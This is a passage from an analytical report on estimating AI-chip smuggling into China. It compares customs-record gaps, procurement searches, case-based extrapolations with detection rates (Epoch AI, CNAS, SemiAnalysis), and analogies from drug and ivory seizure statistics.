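| Eight Blackwells at $500,000 | 6,000 | 48,000 | 120,000 |

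The same gap therefore represents anywhere from 60,000 to 120,000 H100e. Both figures would halve if AI servers made up only half of the gap. The right price is the one on the Chinese import declaration, which may or may not include the broker's markup. The mix of chips matters just as much, but six-digit customs codes do not record it.

Even the highest figure is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. The two are compatible because the gap in the records covers only one route over two years. It would also leave out servers that passed through Malaysia but reached China with papers naming Taiwan as their origin.

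### Missing imports and smuggled antiquities

Economists used mirror statistics to study hidden trade long before AI chips were smuggled. In a 2004 paper on "missing imports", Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. In this case the importers had the reason to lie, because Chinese customs taxed the goods they declared. The gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax. It was smaller where closely related products also carried high taxes, which suggested that importers were declaring heavily taxed goods as similar goods with lower rates.

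In 2009 Fisman and Wei studied antiquities, a closer parallel to chips. Many countries restrict the export of cultural property, but American importers had little reason to hide antiques from US customs. They compared US import records with the exporting countries' records and found larger gaps for countries that surveys rated as more corrupt. The link between corruption and the gap was stronger for countries rich in artefacts. To test whether corrupt countries simply keep poor records, Fisman and Wei repeated the comparison for toys, which there is little reason to smuggle, and found no such pattern.

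Both studies tested whether the gap grew where the incentive to cheat grew, rather than treating the gap itself as a measure of smuggling. This separates smuggling from steady bookkeeping differences. An analyst could apply the same test to chips by checking whether the gap for servers between Malaysia and China widened when Washington tightened its controls while the gap for printers or laptops stayed the same. Tom's Hardware reported a similar pattern one step earlier in the supply chain, where Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began to accelerate right after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Malaysia was also building data centres in this period, so the acceleration alone does not establish diversion.

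Tariff evasion still produces large gaps between export and import records. In 2025 China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States than US customs recorded arriving, according to Bloomberg Government's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026). Up to a quarter of China's shipments to the United States may have escaped tariffs, and fraud is one proposed explanation.

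### Chips named in tenders and shipping papers

National totals don't show chip models, but some documents do. Public institutions in China publish tenders and contract awards for equipment, and some countries' shipment records include the exporter's description of the goods. Researchers can search both sources for "H100" or "A100" and count what they find.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, made through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

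The same report used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS also examined company ownership, because a search for chip names cannot show who controls the buyer. It found that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed may have ties to China. Megaspeed's reported imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 came to $4.6 billion.

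Earlier searches found the same routes. C4ADS (2024) worked with the *New York Times* to review more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and that sent similar hardware to Beijing. Such records seldom establish that the machines a company exported are the same ones it imported. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. Some of these shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS counted, so adding the two totals without comparing individual shipments could count some twice.

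These counts are minimums, provided the documents are genuine and the deliveries took place. C4ADS gives two reasons why its own figures are almost certainly too low. The government records cover about six months, and it counted only chips that a document named. Private companies are not required to publish their purchases, and a search for H100s will miss a shipment that a dealer declared as "computer parts". The size of the shortfall is hard to judge. The $13.4 million of named shipments is less than 0.5% of the $3.0 billion gap between Malaysia and China, but that gap might include legal servers, and some of the named shipments took other routes.

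### When both sides hide the goods

A gap caused by concealment appears only if exactly one of the two records is false.

| Exporter's record | Importer's record | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | None | Most trade |
| False | True | Importer's figure is larger | Antiquities reaching the US |
| True | False | Exporter's figure is larger | Taxed goods entering China from Hong Kong |
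| False | False | None | Goods hidden from both governments |

Smuggling could explain the Malaysian gap only if Chinese importers declared the servers truthfully. They had little reason to lie, because the trade is legal inside China, China charges no tariff on servers, and a registered business can usually recover the value-added tax it pays on them. But after China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, importers of that chip had a reason to deceive Chinese customs. If the gap shrank afterwards, the cause could be less smuggling or better concealment.

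A state hiding chips from treaty inspectors could tell its customs office to leave certain shipments out of the published figures, or exempt a military laboratory from publishing its tenders. Inspectors could still use foreign records. If Taiwan recorded 10,000 servers leaving for a country that declared only 7,000, inspectors could ask about the other 3,000. But if the state bought through dealers in Malaysia who lied on their export forms, Malaysia's export records and the state's import records would both be false, and no gap would appear between them.

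The records of the earlier shipment into Malaysia might still be accurate, because the dealer who ordered the servers had to import them lawfully first. If Malaysia let inspectors in, they could then compare its recorded imports with the machines running or stored there. Chips that a country makes for itself leave no customs record because they never cross a border.

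## Scaling up known smuggling cases

Court files and newspaper investigations describe some smuggling schemes in far more detail than customs records do, often including the chip model, price and route. These sources leave out smugglers who have escaped notice, so analysts have to scale up the known cases. Analysts can multiply the number of dealers by what a typical dealer sells, or add up the known cases and divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Three published estimates of smuggling into China use these methods, and the later two draw on the first.

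### Dealers multiplied by sales

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, in a CNAS working paper titled *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. In October 2023, they had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They raised their estimate after reporters found dealers handling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

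In the pathway Grunewald and Fist considered most likely, shell companies in other countries buy chips from resellers and send them on to China under false labels. They modeled this pathway using the number of distributors and how many chips each sold per month. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted Nvidia chips, and had reached 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number might be half or double the reported figure, and used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed each distributor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

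For ranges this wide, a sensible midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, called the geometric midpoint. It comes to about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month:

75 dealers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips

That is close to the published median. Using the low end of both ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and using the high end gives 1.8 million.

The estimate depends more on sales per dealer than on the number of dealers. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 dealers would have sold 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. Grunewald and Fist extended the range higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger professional smugglers might have avoided the press. But the two noted that reporters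 are more likely to hear about big orders, which would make a typical dealer's sales look higher than they are.

They added a less likely pathway, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. They assumed one to ten fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 63,000 diverted chips a year. They gave a 75% chance that shell companies were the only major route, a 20% chance that cloud fronts operated alongside them, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The two largest cases to surface since then both involve a Southeast Asian company buying tens of thousands of chips, which looks more like a cloud front than a small dealer.

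As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. That implies 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, which roughly agrees with the estimate being checked. However, only some sellers on one of the sites gave a quantity, and some listings were probably fake. The total also measures dealers' stock on one day rather than their sales over a year.

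### Extending the estimate to 2025

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, extends the 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips with a simulation for 2025, which gives a median of 312,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The increase reflects the H20 ban, the arrival of the more powerful Blackwell chips and the *Financial Times* report of $1 billion in smuggling over a few months.

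The same simulation gave a median of 240,000 before US prosecutors announced charges over servers made by the American company Supermicro, and that one case raised the median by 30%.

ChinaTalk's cumulative total is 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. The range was calculated by adding the two years' low ends together and the two high ends together, which is correct only if both years' errors always point the same way. If the errors were partly independent, a low year would sometimes offset a high one and the range would be narrower. The total also counts each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, although Grunewald and Fist's model assumes that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI converts this mix and puts their 2024 figure at 103,000 H100e.

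### Both ends of the trade

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China at two points. Its diversion model estimates the number of chips that leave lawful supply chains, and its resale model estimates the number that dealers sell inside China. A successfully smuggled chip has to pass through both steps, so the totals should roughly agree.

The resale model uses the CNAS ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widens the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because reporters published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the US government was blocking the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. At Epoch's rate of about 24,000 chips per $1 billion, that is roughly 9,600 chips in a quarter, or 38,000 a year, and Epoch set the upper end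 of its range at 40,000.

Epoch also had to model how far dealers' sales rise and fall together, so its simulation drew a separate sales figure for each dealer and added a shock that moves the whole market at once. With 75 dealers, for example, using one figure for all of them would mean that a single high draw made the total enormous. If the 75 figures were unrelated, highs and lows would cancel, and the total would look much more certain than it is.

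Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scales up the count to include the rest. Applying this adjustment to the CNAS sum of 117,000 chips gives about 143,000.

The resale model has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion model has a median of about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch blends them, with more weight on diversion, into its headline median of 660,000. The published estimates compare as follows, in H100e with 90% intervals:

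| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in numbers of chips than in computing power. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model. It also assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

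### The list of cases

The diversion model starts from a list of alleged or admitted cases. These are the entries with more than 1,000 chips:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
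| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Epoch AI puts the total across the Supermicro case, the Megaspeed case and three much smaller ones at about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of that total.

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder, whom they accuse of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Gerut 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro itself. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, all sent in April and May 2025. But they also allege that the sham company could not have stored or used what it bought and that most of its servers went to China.

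Grunewald cites reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the servers. By a rough calculation, they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, a large share of the few hundred megawatts in all of Thailand. Epoch AI therefore allows for anything between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of diverted servers.

The number of chips a smuggler orders can be a poor guide to the number that arrive. The Wire China reported that the man behind Hao Global first agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Epoch counts 1,776, the number that his plea deal indicates reached China. Using the order size instead would have overstated the number smuggled about fourfold.

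Epoch also leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. Gerut describes three people whom prosecutors accuse of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which were to contain restricted chips. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale. Counting that order at eight chips per server would have added about 4,800 chips that never left the seller.

### Choosing a detection rate

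Epoch AI estimates the total from its list of known cases by multiplying by 0.8, its median guess at how accurate the reports are, and dividing by a detection rate with a median of about 25%. It drew the rate from research on other hidden offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

Epoch preferred fraud to drug smuggling as a comparison for chip smuggling because catching a repeat offender exposes past shipments, while seizing a shipment does not. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, officers disrupted two attempts to send chips to China, involving ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s. Prosecutors also traced 400 A100s that had reached China.

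This argument supports a detection rate above the interception rate, but it doesn't show how far above. It applies only to smugglers who trade repeatedly and eventually get caught. Tax authorities can also audit taxpayers at random from a list, whereas export officials have no list of chip buyers. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. On the other hand, chip dealers advertise, unlike tax evaders.

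The corporate fraud figure matches a result by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who measured the rate using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients all had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. The extra frauds that came to light among those clients indicated how many normally stayed hidden. A similar method could work for chips if an inspectorate suddenly examined every large buyer in a region, whether or not it was under suspicion.

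Epoch's main text gives a detection rate of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the narrower range, because the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60% is 24.5%, while that of 10% and 80% is 28.3%. The choice of range hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but it changes the lower end.

The detection rate also depends on when the analyst estimates it. A defence lawyer Gerut interviewed said most export cases take years to develop, and US officials had put a hold on Supermicro shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public. The detection rate for chips smuggled in 2025 should therefore rise as prosecutors finish their work, and an analyst who keeps using 25% as the list of known cases grows will overestimate the total.

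The 25% rate is also specific to one way of finding cases. C4ADS (2026) searched trade records and found shipments worth $13.4 million, or perhaps 450 chips, about 0.3% of the chips on Epoch's list. Dividing 450 by 25% would give 1,800 chips, fewer than several individual cases involved.

### Working the sum

With Epoch's list and its median accuracy, the calculation is:

total = 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ detection rate

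| Detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

The total varies by a factor of eight across the wider range, but by a factor of only about 1.5 across Epoch's 90% range for accuracy, 61% to 94%.

The estimate of 902,000 at a 25% rate is well above Epoch's median of 530,000 for diverted chips. Most of the difference comes from the two big cases, which the simulation does not count in full. On average, it counts about three-quarters of Supermicro's listed value. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips went to China, with an average of half. These adjustments reduce the list's total to about 191,000 H100e, and the same calculation then gives 612,000. Epoch's doubts about the smaller cases and the uneven shape of its ranges would account for the rest.

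An estimate that depends on two cases is also subject to chance. Suppose that smugglers had run eight large schemes of 126,000 H100e each, about a million in all, and that each had a 25% chance of being discovered. On average investigators would find two, and multiplying by four would give the right total. But they would find exactly two only 31% of the time, so even an analyst who knew the true detection rate would usually get the wrong total. There is a 27% chance that investigators would find only one scheme, which would give half the true total, and a 10% chance that they would find none.

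Dividing everything by the same rate also assumes that big and small schemes are equally likely to surface. At 25%, the sum implies that for every scheme the size of Supermicro's there are three more that nobody has found. Big orders attract attention, though. One broker's $120 million order triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia, for instance. If 60% of the volume in schemes as large as the top two came to light but only 10% of the rest, the total would be:

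0.8 × (252,000 ÷ 0.6 + 30,000 ÷ 0.1) = 576,000

These two rates are illustrative, but they bring the total down by more than a third without any change to the list.

Official estimates of human trafficking show how a large gap between known cases and an estimated total can mislead. In 1999 a US government study estimated that 45,000 to 50,000 women and children were trafficked into the country each year. By 2004 the official figure for all victims was 14,500 to 17,500. The *Washington Post* reported in 2007 that the government had identified 1,362 victims since 2000, about 1% of the number implied by the 2004 estimate. Either officials were missing nearly all victims or the estimate was much too high, and the count of known victims could not show which was true. Government auditors had already complained that one person had produced the estimate without documenting all the work.

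### The Megaspeed audit

Megaspeed accounts for 39% of Epoch's list, although nobody has shown that it smuggled any chips. Epoch counts the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in late 2025, when it audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and located 86,000 of at least 136,000. The 136,000 figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as Thairath Online reported, and more than half of those chips were Blackwells.

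In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its audit had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips, while Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Grunewald.

Several facts have kept the doubts alive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises Bloomberg's findings:

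- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.
- Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia says that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Malaysian records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November.

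The undercount may matter most, because if Nvidia's record of Megaspeed's purchases was 50,000 chips short, the audit could match that record even with 50,000 chips missing. That would also explain why Nvidia was satisfied in November while customs data pointed to a large gap. But the reports do not establish that the 50,000 chips missing from the sales count are the same ones missing from the audit.

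The late imports could help Megaspeed's case. The 136,000 total runs through November 2025, so it probably includes the 17,544 GB300s that arrived that month. If those chips were still in transit or in boxes when Nvidia's staff visited, the real gap at the time was nearer 32,000. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November 2026 the company at the centre of the controversy around Huang announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. Huang told senators in December that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed.

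Without Megaspeed, the list falls to 171,000 H100e and the totals fall by 39%. The table also shows a stricter estimate that excludes Megaspeed and counts only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that the indictment explicitly places in China. These servers amount to about 29,000 H100e, assuming the same mix of chips.

| Cases counted | Listed (H100e) | Total at 10% | Total at 25% | Total at 80% |
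|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282,000 | 2,256,000 | 902,000 | 282,000 |
| Without Megaspeed | 171,000 | 1,368,000 | 547,000 | 171,000 |
| Without Megaspeed, Supermicro at $510 million | 59,000 | 470,000 | 188,000 | 59,000 |

The bottom row should not be read as the cautious estimate. If Megaspeed's chips never went to China, it is right to remove them and keep the same detection rate. But removing a case only because prosecutors have not yet proved it also requires a lower detection rate, because a smaller share of smuggling ends in proof than leads to an accusation. The lower rate pushes the total back up.

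### Cases that came to light later

Epoch's list covers what was public by April 2026, and more has come out since. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report is based on two people who know the executive. The average price, about $31,000 a chip, is the same as in Epoch's Supermicro entry, so the two figures are consistent.

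If all 240,000 were H100s, adding them would raise Epoch's list from 282,000 to 522,000 H100e. If they had the same mix as Megaspeed's missing chips, they alone would amount to more than 500,000 H100e. If the detection rate is still 25%, the all-H100 case raises the estimated total to about 1.7 million, just above the top of Epoch's interval. If the total is instead 660,000, about 63% of it has now been detected, after the same allowance for accuracy. The report doesn't include enough information to tell which is right.

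It is also unclear how many of the 240,000 chips were already on the list. Some may have been Megaspeed's, and if all 50,000 of its missing chips were among them, the new total would be 472,000 H100e instead of 522,000.

Two smaller cases raise the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* cites Chinese tax invoices showing that the company Sharetronic obtained about 300 restricted servers and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million. Most were made by Supermicro, so they could be part of the scheme in the US indictment, but they could also have come through someone else. In the other case, a Chinese national faces charges of smuggling 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips at eight per server.

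Epoch AI acknowledges that its own evidence may also overlap. The $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro scheme, since dealers often mentioned that brand. Counting a chip both when it leaves a front company and when a dealer sells it inflates the total if the two counts are added together, but not if they are used in separate models. Journalists and prosecutors rarely publish the serial numbers that would reveal a duplicate.

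### Nvidia's account and a higher estimate

Nvidia long maintained that few or no chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. A year later a spokesperson told Gerut that enforcement was "rigorous and effective" and that smuggling was a recipe for failure because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. A lack of support could make smuggled chips fail sooner or work less well in large clusters, but it would not reduce the number that arrive.

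The company has since changed its position. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happened after manufacturers had built the chips into servers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

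SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total than any of the case-based models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They rely on supply-chain tracking, which has consistently shown more GPUs leaving factories than data centres outside China report installing, so they don't have to assume a detection rate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the power into about 1.5 million chips at 1,000 watts each. At the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave's disclosures imply for a whole data centre, the total would be about a million.

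Multiplying Epoch's 157,000 listed chips by 0.8 and dividing by those totals gives a detection rate of about 12% for a million chips and 8% for 1.5 million, around the bottom of Epoch's range. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because the SemiAnalysis figure includes chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch's list ends. The SemiAnalysis figure is also the result of a subtraction, so it would include chips in unreported data centres outside China as if they had been smuggled in.

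Nvidia may eventually have better evidence of diversion. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are. If a large and representative group of buyers ran it, the share of chips found in the wrong country would give a direct measure of diversion. But smugglers would have the strongest reason to refuse the software, and Huang said that not every customer or country would accept it.

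## Inferring flows from seizures

Customs officers sometimes stop smuggled goods on the way, and most countries count what they seize. Analysts of the drug trade have long used these counts to estimate how much got past. The formula is short:

F = S ÷ q

If officers seize a quantity S and the interception rate is q, smugglers sent F = S/q and delivered F − S. If officers seize 50 servers and the rate is 10%, smugglers sent 500 and delivered 450. If the rate is 2%, they sent 2,500 and delivered 2,450.

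The seized quantity, S, comes from a customs log, but nobody logs the shipments that get through. The Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Drug Flows and Seizures in the United States* (2019), a briefing for US lawmakers, calls the share of drugs stopped at the border "unknowable". An analyst can calculate the seizure rate, q, by dividing seizures by a separate estimate of the flow, such as drug production. Dividing the same seizures by that q just returns the original flow estimate. The rate becomes useful when the analyst applies it to another year, country or product, but it may be wrong there.

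### The 10% rule

A common rule of thumb is that authorities stop about 10% of smuggled drugs. Official figures are close to that in some years and far from it in others. *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Peter Reuter, 1988) compares US cocaine seizures with low and high estimates of imports. By those estimates, officers seized 2–4% of imports in 1981, 7–12% in 1982–84 and 16–23% in 1985.

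Later American figures are just as scattered. The U.S. Coast Guard projected a seizure rate of 12.5% for drugs at sea in fiscal year 1999. The White House drug policy office's *2010 National Drug Control Strategy* stated that traffickers had long succeeded 75–80% of the time, which implies losses of 20–25%. For 2019, the Department of Homeland Security put the rate at 2.1%, or 19,000 kg seized out of an estimated 905,000 kg. *US Cocaine Seizure Effectiveness Rate, 2016-2020*, a page on the drug statistics site Drug Policy Facts, reproduces that calculation.

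These rates cover different parts of the journey. The Homeland Security figure starts from the cocaine still heading for the United States after earlier losses, while the ONDCP figure covers the whole trip from South America. A consignment that faces a 10% chance of seizure at each of five stages has a 41% chance of being caught somewhere along the route. Rates of 10% at one border and 40% worldwide could therefore both be true.

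Worldwide estimates for cocaine are much higher than 10%. Farrel (1995), in *Global Rate of Interception of Illicit Opiates and Cocaine 1980-94*, divided reported seizures by estimated production and found that authorities intercepted perhaps a third or more of cocaine in the early 1990s, against less than a fifth of opiates (opium, morphine and heroin). For 1998 the UN drug office calculated 46% for cocaine and 17% for opiates. Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy* quotes the office doubting its own estimate of cocaine production. If production was higher than estimated, the true interception rate was lower, but the office had no independent measure of the flow to check this.

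### Cocaine, heroin and purity

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports production as pure cocaine but reports seizures at the weight officers recorded, including cutting agents and moisture. To compare them, an analyst has to multiply the seized weight by its purity. UNODC's *Cocaine purities* puts the average purity of wholesale cocaine at 61.7% in 2010 and 68.9% in 2024.

The table below applies those averages, using the 2024 purity for 2023 as well. The 2010 figures come from a *World Drug Report* passage on Drug Policy Facts, the 2023 figures from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and the 2024 production figure from Cyprus Mail (2026). The 2024 seizure figure is calculated by applying the 70% growth from 2020 to 2024 that UNODC's *Trends in global seizures* reports to the 1,424 tons seized in 2020.

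| Year | Made (tons, pure) | Seized (tons, as weighed) | Seized ÷ made, unadjusted | Seized ÷ made, adjusted for purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 788–1,060 | 694 | 65–88% | 40–54% |
| 2023 | 3,708 | 2,275 | 61% | 42% |
| 2024 | 4,100 | about 2,420 | 59% | 41% |

The adjustment lowers the apparent rate by about a third but is still rough. Wholesale cocaine averaged 76% purity in 2024 in the parts of the Americas nearest to production, where officers now make most seizures. At that purity the 2023 rate would be 47%. When two agencies cooperate on a seizure at sea, both may report it, which would make the true rate lower.

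Cocaine seizures followed production over the long run. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two from 2005 to 2024, but any two quantities that grow for twenty years will correlate strongly. Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Worldwide Cocaine Seizures According to UNODC* reports that manufacture rose by 75% from 2010 to 2020 and seized weight by 125%. An analyst who assumed a fixed interception rate would therefore have overstated the growth of the trade. Part of the difference reflects a change in where officers looked. South America's share of seizures rose from 40% in 1998 to 64% in 2024 as governments tried to stop cocaine before it left the region.

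Heroin shows that stockpiling also makes seizures harder to interpret. World opium production fell by 72% between 2021 and 2024, after the Taliban banned opium poppies, and opiate seizures fell by a similar 66%. But UNODC's *Opium production and opiate seizures* reports that seizures began to fall before the ban took effect, apparently because traders were building up stocks instead of shipping. Afghan stocks reached an estimated 13,200 tons of opium in 2022, more than six times world output in 2025. Seizures track goods in transit, so they miss goods in storage. A dealer who stored smuggled servers to wait for a better price would lower the seizure count in the same way.

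### Why seizures can rise while trafficking falls

The quantity seized depends on how much smugglers send, how hard officers look and how well smugglers hide the goods. Suppose smugglers cut their shipments from 1,000 tons to 800, while a new police unit raises the interception rate from 10% to 15%. Seizures rise from 100 tons to 120 even though the trade has shrunk. *Drug Interdiction*, a report by US government auditors at the GAO, notes that falling seizures may also mean a programme is working, because it has scared off some smugglers or pushed others onto new routes.

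Reuter tested the effect with a computer model of cocaine smuggling into the United States, in which smugglers choose among eleven routes to keep their costs down. Ten routes initially carry a 20% chance of seizure, and the eleventh, a costly land crossing by individual couriers, carries 10%. When Reuter raised the risk on the ten routes to 50%, seizures rose from 32.5 tons to 78.2, while the cocaine reaching users fell from 127.5 tons to 97.5. Total shipments rose only from 160 tons to about 176. An analyst who still assumed a 20% seizure rate would have estimated shipments at 391 tons, more than twice the true figure.

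Reuter doubted that any government could raise the risk on every air and sea route at once. When the risk rose on only five routes in the model, smugglers moved much of their traffic to the others. Seizures still rose from 31.4 tons to 58.3, but consumption fell by only 15%. Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993) developed the model further in *Simulation of Adaptive Response* and warned that quick estimates of interdiction's effects may be too optimistic if they ignore such adaptation.

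Real smugglers adapted in similar ways. The Coast Guard's average marijuana seizure fell from ten tons in 1978 to five in 1986, as smugglers spread their cargo over more boats. Stopping a small boat takes about as much work as stopping a large one, so the same patrols caught less of the trade. Cocaine traffickers started using Mexico as a staging point when air patrols increased elsewhere. Chip smugglers also appear to change routes. *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan-China Semiconductor Crackdown* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, describes traffic moving to Vietnam when Thailand came under scrutiny and names Japan as a newly identified route.

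Reuter mainly objected to using seized weight as a measure of success at all. Drugs cost far less at the border than on the street, so smugglers can replace a lost load for a small part of its final value. He proposed measuring the replacement cost, which shows up in prices. The price of the goods also affects how carefully smugglers protect them. The price of a kilogram of cocaine in Colombia fell from $9,200 in 1983 to $7,500 in 1986. Reuter suggested that cheaper cocaine alone might explain the rise in seizures, because smugglers had less reason to pay for safer transport.

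AI servers are expensive to replace, which should make smugglers more careful and lower the interception rate. But the profits are also large. Wondrasek puts the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $400,000 in the United States and $1.1 million on China's grey market. If officers stopped 10% of shipments, smugglers would spend about $444,000 on servers for each one delivered. Ignoring other costs, smuggling would stay profitable until officers stopped about 64% of shipments. Seizures at close to the usual rates would therefore do little to reduce the flow, and a rise in seizures would not show that it had fallen.

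### Two unknown rates in the ivory trade

Seizure statistics have another weakness, which is that governments don't report everything they seize. Underwood, Burn and Milliken (2013), in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, built a model that treats the two failures separately. They used about 11,900 seizures from 1996 to 2011 in a database kept for the CITES wildlife treaty. For each country, year and type of ivory, the model says:

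expected reports = T × s × r

T is the number of illegal transactions, s is the share that officers seize (the seizure rate) and r is the share of seizures that reach the database (the reporting rate). A transaction is any shipment of illegal ivory, from a tourist's carving to a container of tusks.

Nobody can observe s or r directly, so Underwood and colleagues looked for measurable stand-ins. They tried fourteen and kept four:

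- For the seizure rate, they used a World Bank score for the rule of law and a "law enforcement ratio" from the previous year. The ratio is the share of all seizures involving a country that the country made itself. If ivory keeps turning up abroad after passing through a port whose own officers found none, the ratio is zero.
- For the reporting rate, they used the share of its required annual reports that a country had sent to CITES, and the share of its seizure records that arrived through automatic systems or active requests instead of by chance. This last measure had the largest effect of the four.

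The adjustment could change which country ranked higher. Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of uncarved ivory than the United States, but most of its records came from charities, while the United States sends its records automatically. After correcting for seizure and reporting rates, the model put Cameroon level with the United States from 1996 to 1998 and increasingly ahead afterwards.

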